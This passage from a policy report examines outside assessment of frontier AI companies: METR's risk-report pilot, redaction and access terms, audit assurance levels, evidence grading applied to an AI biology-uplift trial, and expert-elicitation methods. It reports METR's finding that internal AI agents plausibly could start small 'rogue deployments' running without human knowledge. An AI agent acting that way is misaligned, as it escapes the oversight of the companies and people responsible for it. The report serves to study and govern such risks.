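4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
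5. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a near-final draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions after their comments.

METR's own tests supplied part of the evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. METR also used public reports and incidents that companies had described to it privately. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but did not have the means to make them highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop them.

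This conclusion is more useful than any METR could have drawn from public models, because it covers the systems companies were using. METR says the depth of access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But that limit applied only to February and March. METR published the report on 19 May, two months after the assessment window closed, and it expected that rogue deployments could plausibly become substantially more robust in the coming months.

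The best feature of the design is the separation between the fourth and fifth steps, which let each company protect its secrets without controlling METR's conclusion. The separation is imperfect because a company can make a claim easier to dismiss by withholding the evidence for it. Still, it gave METR more independence than earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some of its evaluation reports to companies for approval.

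METR was unusually frank about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the release of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth began the process and left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so unannounced departures could make an industry look safer than it is. Even if no company leaves, an assessor who knows that one could has a reason to avoid upsetting participants.

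Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note to readers. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

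For the same reason, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most careful authors would drop such claims anyway. Avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a regulator or customer may need to know which company has the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to believe. But it also called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public, which suggests that it does not want later assessors to copy these terms.

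### The second round and the price of deeper access

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had not published one by early December. Since the pilot, it has reviewed individual companies' risk reports and investigated the Hugging Face breach. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. This work can't show whether risks inside the four companies have risen together since March, so it doesn't replace a second industry-wide round.

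METR has meanwhile gained much deeper access to one of these companies, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to tell readers about these redactions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

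Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. That argument is serious, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed without seeing the redacted passages. An independent referee with access to the full text could decide whether each redaction was justified. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing unredacted reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators, either of which could do part of this job.

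The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, yet the company redacted nothing. They had seen only its internal risk report. METR saw far more for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. An assessor with more access learns more that a company will want to hide, so a review without redactions may only mean that the assessor saw little.

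The terms have been changing quickly. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights. Six METR staff also get office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require "narrowly defined"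 redactions.

McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show that Anthropic broke the new terms. The first report under those terms will be a better test. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as saying that it will openly describe its scope, access and other limitations. That description will be the first place to look for how many redactions METR disputed and whether Anthropic gave way.

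Even with generous access, outside evaluators may not yet have much to verify. Cotra (2026) raises this doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, although she thinks they have a valuable role. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that somebody could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An assessor's verdict is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and other researchers can improve on that judgement only if they see the evidence. This makes redaction more harmful in AI than in financial auditing, where accountants broadly agree on what to check.

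### What the access is for

Developers and prospective auditors differ on what outside assessment should achieve. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three functions. An assessor can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons. If a company finds that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, an outsider might rerun the decisive tests.

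In this account, outside assessment complements a company's own safety work, the company chooses when and how deeply to involve an assessor, and the assessor should receive only the information necessary. That limit is reasonable for a narrow task such as repeating a test, but it works poorly for finding a problem that nobody at the company suspects, because the company can't know in advance which records the search would need.

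Brundage and colleagues start from what outsiders need in order to trust a company. They want auditors to verify its claims and compare its practices with outside standards, using "deep, secure access" to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including internal use of AI and the way managers make safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit can support:

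- AAL-1 is the best of practice as it stood in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
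- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4, also out of reach, would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in a way that mattered.

The Frontier Risk Report had some features of AAL-2, since it assessed companies as organisations and used a lot of private information. But it relied partly on what the companies told METR and did not try to rule out deception. A government should therefore treat the report as strong evidence about what the companies showed METR, but weaker evidence about anything they may have withheld.

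Both documents reflect their authors' positions. The Forum speaks for the companies that would open their records, while several of Brundage's co-authors, including some METR staff, work for organisations that carry out such assessments. Even so, the documents agree on several points, including the need for secure handling, expertise and independent judgement. They disagree mainly about who decides how much the assessor sees. The Brundage position is the better starting point for a shared assessment, because governments and rival companies have little reason to rely on an assessment if the developer alone set its scope. The Forum's three functions are still useful for deciding which records a particular question requires.

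### A checklist of access terms

METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A new body could use it as a first draft of its own terms. The sponsors should settle those terms before anyone sees evidence, while neither side knows whom the findings will embarrass. If they can't get every term they want, they should insist on the rights to publish conclusions and to disclose the assessment's limits, because readers can then take the missing terms into account when deciding how far to trust the findings.

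| Term to agree | What its omission costs |
|---|---|
| The scope covers internal models and practices | The assessment misses the most capable systems and any harm that begins inside the company |
| Every company answers the same core questions | The assessor can't combine the answers into a judgement on the industry |
| The assessor can interview staff in private | The official account goes unchallenged by the people who know where it is wrong |
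| The assessor publishes a list of what it could not see | Readers mistake a gap in access for the absence of a problem |
| The company can't veto conclusions | Only findings that the company can tolerate reach the public |
| Redactions need a stated ground, and the assessor may disclose and dispute them | Readers can't tell whether the missing evidence mattered |
| A referee, board or regulator receives the full text | Nobody outside the company can check the assessor's judgement |
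| A company that leaves after an agreed date does so publicly | The worst performers can disappear from the results |
| The company has a short, fixed period to correct errors | Mistakes survive, or negotiation delays the report until it is out of date |
| The assessor discloses payments, free model use and other benefits | Critics can attribute any mild finding to dependence on the company |
| The assessor meets agreed security rules | Companies have a good reason to refuse access, and a leak could end the whole scheme |
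| The agreement states who may use the evidence for enforcement | Lawyers advise staff to write less down and to volunteer nothing |

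## Grading the evidence and stating uncertainty

Once an assessment body has access to studies, test results and company records of uneven quality, its members must decide how strongly this evidence supports each finding, and say so in words that different readers will understand in the same way. The IPCC has a system for findings of any kind, from a measured temperature to a projected crop loss. Medicine has a stricter one, called GRADE, which reviewers mostly use to judge whether a treatment works. Both can handle evidence about AI, although their designers did not have to account for the replacement of AI models every few months.

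### The IPCC's two scales

In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors to judge each finding by the evidence for it and the agreement about it. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be low, medium or high. Authors combine the two into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high.

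No formula sets the confidence level, so two teams could choose different levels for medium evidence and high agreement, as long as confidence generally rises with both. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two terms, without a confidence level. They should present findings of low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and explain why they included them.

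Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. For probabilities, the IPCC has a separate scale of likelihood:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
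| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should pick the more informative term or, if they know enough, give the numbers. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea, because the term means a probability between 33% and 66%. They should state the likelihood of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding, and they can then leave out the confidence level.

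A new body most needs to copy the requirement for a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors got from the evidence to the grade. It includes the standards they applied, how they reconciled conflicting studies and what they assumed. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their own judgements before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it.

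IPCC authors have not always used the system well. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" in brackets after a general statement tells the reader little more than "we think that". This criticism is fair when the statement has no traceable account.

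### Medicine's GRADE system

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of evidence at four levels. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The definitions of the levels below follow *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults*, a medical review that used GRADE, and the wording follows *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

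| Certainty | What it means | How to word the finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | The estimate lies close to the true effect | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The estimate is probably close, but could be substantially wrong | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The estimate may be substantially wrong | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | The estimate is probably substantially wrong | We are very uncertain whether it does |

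Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating, which *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies.
- Imprecision: too little data to tell an important effect from a trivial one.
- Inconsistency: studies that disagree for no obvious reason.
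- Indirectness: studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Publication bias: a suspicion that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished.

A rating can go up if the effect is large, if it increases with dose, or if there are signs that any remaining distortion would have made the effect look smaller than it is. According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), each reason usually moves the rating by one or two levels, and the lowest possible rating is "very low".

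An assessment body that borrows from both the IPCC and GRADE has to be careful with the word "likely". The IPCC uses it to mean a probability of at least 66%, while GRADE uses it to signal moderate certainty, with no number attached. A report that mixes the two meanings without saying so will mislead even careful readers.

### One biology trial, graded twice

Governments worry that AI could help people with no training do hazardous laboratory work, such as making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The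 AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, for which the researchers used a harmless stand-in. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some other measures, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

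Under GRADE, the trial starts at high certainty, and its design gives little reason to lower that rating. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The researchers relaxed the test for successful virus production after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group.

Imprecision is a much bigger problem, because only nine people completed the sequence. The ratio between the groups was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, AI could have led to anything from about 5 fewer to 11 more successes per 100 novices. The panel has to decide how large an increase would matter, which is a value judgement. If it settles on three per 100, the interval includes both an important increase and an important decrease. In such cases Guyatt and colleagues usually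 take off two levels, which would lower the rating to low. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* allows reviewers to consider taking off three levels if there are far too few events, so a stricter panel could defend a rating of very low.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A minister would therefore be badly misled by reading "no significant difference" as "no difference".

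The age of the models lowers the grade further if the question is about current AI. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel from the covid pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths, but the omicron variant then replaced the variants studied in those trials. Laboratory tests suggested the antibodies would hardly work against it. A World Health Organization panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs, although nobody had run a new trial.

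An AI panel has less evidence to work with. Models have improved a great deal on written tests since mid-2025, but Hong and colleagues found that strong scores may overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better scores are therefore a good reason to doubt that the old result still holds, but a weak basis for estimating what the result would be now. Lowering the evidence grade one more level, to very low, seems right for current models. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

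The trial also differed from the real danger in smaller ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which probably made their work easier than a real attempt. But they could work for only four hours a day, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so a determined person might do better.

Publication bias is harder to judge. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises suspicion when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry, and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund this trial. Registering the trial in advance protects against selective reporting of its results, but doesn't show whether a developer has an unpublished trial of its own. An assessor with access to company records should ask about unpublished trials.

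The IPCC's system leads to a similar conclusion. Evidence is limited, since there is one substantial trial and a few very small ones. Agreement is arguably low, because written tests suggest that AI should help a good deal, but the substantial trial did not confirm this. Experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The panel should therefore report "limited evidence" and "low agreement" and give no confidence level.

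The pooled estimate from the statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat on a typical task, which falls within the IPCC's range for "likely". A panel that wrote "AI likely helps novices" on that basis would break the rule that stating a likelihood requires high confidence, because the figure depends on one trial and on a model that the researchers chose after seeing the data.

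A panel could defend this statement: "In one trial, mid-2025 AI models may have made little or no difference to the share of novices who completed the core steps of producing a virus (low certainty; limited evidence, low agreement). The trial was too small to rule out a doubling. We are very uncertain about the effect of current models." The possibility of a doubling matters most to anyone planning for a catastrophe. For the same reason, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report unlikely but severe possibilities. The subject is serious enough to justify publishing a finding graded this low.

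### What readers make of the words

Readers do not necessarily follow a definition given in an annex. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested this in an experiment published in *Psychological Science* in 2009. They gave 223 people 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some people saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range printed beside the word in the sentence.

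Readers interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean considerably less than 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean considerably more than 10%, even when they could look up the official meanings. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their answers closer to the IPCC's meaning and helped them distinguish between the terms, regardless of their views.

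Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the samples, they again found that seeing the range in the sentence helped readers more than having the table, but many answers still fell outside the official range. The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports for a living may do better. Still, writing "very likely (90–100%)" every time adds only a few characters, and a new body has little reason not to do it.

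### Glyphosate, hazard and risk

Readers can also misunderstand what a grade describes. In March 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its working group had found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence of ways the chemical could cause cancer. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

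IARC and EFSA reached different conclusions partly because they had different evidence and weighed it differently. IARC used publicly available studies and considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA concentrated on the pure chemical and also had unpublished studies from manufacturers. They disagreed, too, about whether the tumours in some of the animal studies were due to glyphosate or to chance. The common explanation, that IARC assessed hazard and EFSA assessed risk, is only partly right, because EFSA's sentence was about hazard too.

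The difference between hazard and risk does explain how a later finding could differ from IARC's. In May 2016, a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet. Both could be right, since a chemical may be capable of causing cancer and still do no harm in the amounts people eat. But to the public, one part of the World Health Organization appeared to contradict another.

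IARC's vocabulary made this worse. "Probably" sounds like it describes a person's chance of getting cancer, but IARC uses it for the strength of the evidence and gives it no numerical meaning. In October 2015, the agency put processed meat in the same top category as tobacco, and had to explain that this did not make bacon as dangerous as smoking. In 2017, California added glyphosate to its list of chemicals "known" to cause cancer, under a law that relies on IARC's classifications. "Known" is stronger than IARC's "probably", and neither word indicates how much exposure would be dangerous.

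An AI panel could cause the same confusion with a finding about biology. The trial by Hong and colleagues concerns a hazard, AI's ability to help a novice with certain laboratory tasks. The risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials and what would stop them. A panel that has graded only the hazard should say so in the same sentence as the grade, because journalists and legislators will quote that sentence without the rest of the chapter.

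### How the AI reports state confidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the strength of evidence in ordinary prose rather than on a formal scale like the IPCC's. Bengio and colleagues call some evidence robust, note where other evidence is thin, and cite the studies they rely on. Readers can therefore find the sources for most claims, but they can't see how the authors weighed them or whether "robust" means the same thing in every chapter. The January 2025 edition helpfully put an asterisk beside references that AI companies had published or largely written.

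Claims in the United Nations panel's preliminary report are harder to trace to their evidence. The report's opening chapters don't define any terms for confidence or likelihood. The main text has numbered citations, but the executive summary, which most officials will read, has none. According to the summary, advanced AI "may allow novice private actors" to misuse it in fields including biotechnology. In GRADE, "may" would signal low certainty, but here a reader can't tell whether it reflects a judgement about the evidence or ordinary caution.

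Small errors also get through because the links are missing. According to the summary, automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. The main text gives the same figure for data throughput, but a laboratory can collect data ten times faster without finding useful materials ten times faster. An author who had to write a traceable account for that sentence would probably have noticed the mismatch.

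Elsewhere the panel draws a conclusion from conflicting results that a GRADE reviewer would have recorded as a problem. It cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Denmark, as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be so, but the studies might also have covered different kinds of workers or measured the effect differently. The reviewer would rule out these explanations before attributing the difference to institutions.

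Before the panel had any members, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University argued in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that the panel needed a method it could repeat each year, so that governments could tell whether a risk had grown or shrunk. Published grades would help if the panel also recorded why each grade changed. A finding may become less certain because a new study contradicts it or because the models it describes have gone out of use, and those call for different responses. The panel could begin with the dozen or so findings that matter most in its 2027 report, since grading every sentence would take more time than an annual schedule allows.

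## Eliciting and combining expert probabilities when data are scarce

A panel that has graded its evidence as weak may still have to estimate how likely a disaster is, because somebody has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. If the disaster has rarely or never happened, the probability has to come largely from expert judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such probabilities from experts. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for about 50 years, and they made a serious mistake at the start.

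### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the work. His team estimated that a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, would happen about once per 20,000 reactor-years. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, without a melt. That record is compatible with a true rate as high as about one melt per 100 reactor-years, so it could not show that reactors were as safe as the team estimated.

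The team got this number by breaking accidents into steps. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Engineers estimate the probability of each step from records, or from judgement where there are no records, and combine the results.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a maintenance error, they fail together about once in 1,000. Ignoring these shared causes makes the system look about ten times safer than it is.

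In its press release on the study, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. After members of Congress complained, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were too narrow, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much." They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of shared causes. They also found that the study team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft, and that the executive summary described the report poorly and understated its uncertainties.

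The industry's reply was only partly reassuring. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on earlier critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were 13 times too small.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission also stopped regarding the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took account of the criticisms, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would get the Lewis review with it.

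In March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that the method was useful for ranking dangers. Part of the reactor's core melted after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Engineers can often tell which of two failures is more likely without knowing how likely either is, because an error that affects both estimates alike doesn't change their order.

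The NRC kept using probabilistic risk assessment, but with more outside criticism. When it updated the study in the late 1980s, the second draft went through two peer reviews, one sponsored by the NRC and one by the American Nuclear Society. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, had doubted that any such calculation could give high confidence that a risk was far below the upper limit set by experience. Better reviewing does not remove that doubt, which is stronger for AI because there is less experience and the systems change faster.

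### Two earthquake studies and the SSHAC procedure

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Both used many experts and much the same science, yet for most sites their mean estimates differed significantly, and their medians much less. One very high estimate can raise a mean sharply but has little effect on a median, so the gap between the studies depended a good deal on how each handled its outliers.

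The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), under Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that such disagreements came mainly from procedure. Their remedy was to separate jobs that experts tend to mix up:

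- A proponent argues for a particular model or interpretation.
- An evaluator weighs all the interpretations, including his or her own, and tests the evidence for each.
- An integrator combines them into one distribution that shows how much support each deserves.

The same person can take different roles at different times but must know which one they are in at the time. A geologist who has spent ten years defending a theory may be an excellent proponent of it but a poor evaluator.

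NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) sets out the current version of the procedure. A large study begins with evaluation. The team collects the data and models that could matter and holds a first workshop to identify gaps and the issues that affect the answer most. At a second workshop, proponents of rival models defend them against one another and answer the team's questions. In the integration stage that follows, the team builds a preliminary model, weights the interpretations it finds defensible, and calculates which of its choices change the result. After a third workshop to challenge those choices, the team settles on a final model and documents its reasons.

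In what the guidelines call participatory peer review, a separate panel follows the work from the start. The panel checks whether the team considered the relevant evidence fairly and justified its weights, and it must send the sponsor a closing letter before the review counts as complete. Reviewers who arrive at the end can do little about a badly chosen set of experts, but as Budnitz and colleagues admitted, reviewers who advise throughout lose some of their independence.

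The procedure has four levels:

| Level | How the integrator learns what experts think |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and talks informally to researchers |
| 2 | Also contacts the authors of important studies and other specialists |
| 3 | Also brings them together in workshops to challenge one another |
| 4 | Works with a formal panel, whose members each evaluate the evidence and give their own distributions |

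Cost and effort rise most between levels 2 and 3. In 1997 the committee thought an important study might justify a million dollars or more. The NRC now treats levels 3 and 4 as equally good grounds for regulatory confidence. A new assessment body could run a level 2 study on most questions and hold workshops only for the few questions where experts disagree and the answer would change a decision.

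### Representing a community without consensus

The committee wanted the result to represent the views of the whole informed technical community, as they would be if every expert in the field had seen the same data and heard the same arguments. The panel was a sample of that community. In a level 4 study, panel members first give their own views and then estimate how opinion is distributed among their colleagues.

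Budnitz and colleagues asked experts to agree only that the final distribution fairly represented the range of informed opinion. They thought consensus on a single answer was rarely achievable and dangerous to force, because a group under pressure to agree may hide its uncertainty. An expert who thinks a fault produces a large earthquake every 300 years can accept a distribution that gives some weight to 3,000 years without giving up their own estimate. At the committee's workshops, experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking they would choose, but they gave remarkably similar answers when asked to spread weights over all the models.

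Equal weights can let one extreme expert determine the mean, as the study's sponsors warned, so an integrator may give an extreme view less weight if the evidence for it is poor. The drawback is that the outlier may be right and the rest of the community wrong, in which case an accurate summary of what experts believe will include their shared mistake.

The 2018 guidelines emphasise whether an interpretation is technically defensible more than how many experts hold it. The team should leave out an indefensible model rather than give it a token weight to look inclusive. That is sensible, but it makes the team's judgement decisive. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, so users have to rely on the procedure and the reviewers.

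For AI, the harder problem would be deciding who belongs to the informed community. Seismologists broadly recognise one another's qualifications, but a panel on loss of control over AI would have to choose among machine learning researchers, security specialists and people who have studied the question for years outside universities. These groups may give very different answers, so sponsors should publish their selection rule before they collect any estimates, and report the results by group.

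### Cooke's classical model

SSHAC relies on integrators to judge the experts' arguments. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts themselves. He called his method the classical model and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers seed questions, often ten or more, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know. A volcanologist might estimate the volume of ash from past eruptions before estimating how much the next one will produce.

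For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers compare these expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*, using a measure of discrepancy:

*I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)*

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least this badly on *N* questions. The organisers calculate it by comparing *2N × I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do this badly.

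Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions. One true value falls below Anna's 5th percentile, one falls above her 95th, and the other eight are split evenly around her medians. Her calibration score is about 0.83. Two true values fall below Ben's 5th percentile, two fall above his 95th, and the other six are split evenly around his medians. His score is about 0.10.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rises as the expert's distributions narrow relative to a flat background distribution. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If Ben's information score is 2 and Anna's is 1, and both pass the cut-off, Ben's product is 0.20 and Anna's is 0.83, so Anna gets about 80% of the total weight. The organisers then use these weights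 to average the experts' distributions on the questions of interest.

Weights fitted to the seed questions will look good on those same questions, so a fairer test uses some of them to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 professional studies, setting weights with 80% of the seed questions each time. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplied calibration by information. The performance-weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions, but they scored higher because their information scores were about twice as high.

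Whether that is better depends on the decision. A planner choosing between two project dates may accept somewhat worse calibration to get a much narrower range. Someone designing a containment system may prefer the wider range because a surprise would be disastrous.

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned the method's advantage after testing it by leaving out one seed question at a time. Cooke replied that this test was biased against performance weighting, because removing a question can change the weights in a way that penalises the combination on that same question. The later results weaken Clemen's objection, but Cooke helped produce them, and they come from studies designed for his method.

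Small samples are another problem. Anna's score is eight times Ben's because of two answers out of ten. Cooke and others later found that differences among experts were too persistent to be explained by chance. This supports weighting in general, but not any particular weight from a short test.

The method also assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the real one. That is plausible when the seed questions are about ash volumes and the real one is about eruptions, but it is much less plausible that someone who predicts next year's AI test scores well will also judge well whether an AI system could escape control. Seed questions about security incidents, the results of unpublished trials and how quickly companies fix reported faults would be more relevant. If organisers can't write ten relevant questions, weighting the experts equally is easier to defend.

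### How to pool three answers

Even with equal weights, probabilities can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose three experts put the probability of a serious accident at 1%, 5% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 12%. Another method is to convert each probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and take the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.061, which converts back to a probability of 5.8%.

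The two rules react to different outliers:

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5.8% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| 1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 14.4% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if the most confident optimist says 0.01% instead of 1%. The same change cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three-quarters, and a single expert who says zero makes the whole result zero. A pessimist has more influence on the arithmetic mean.

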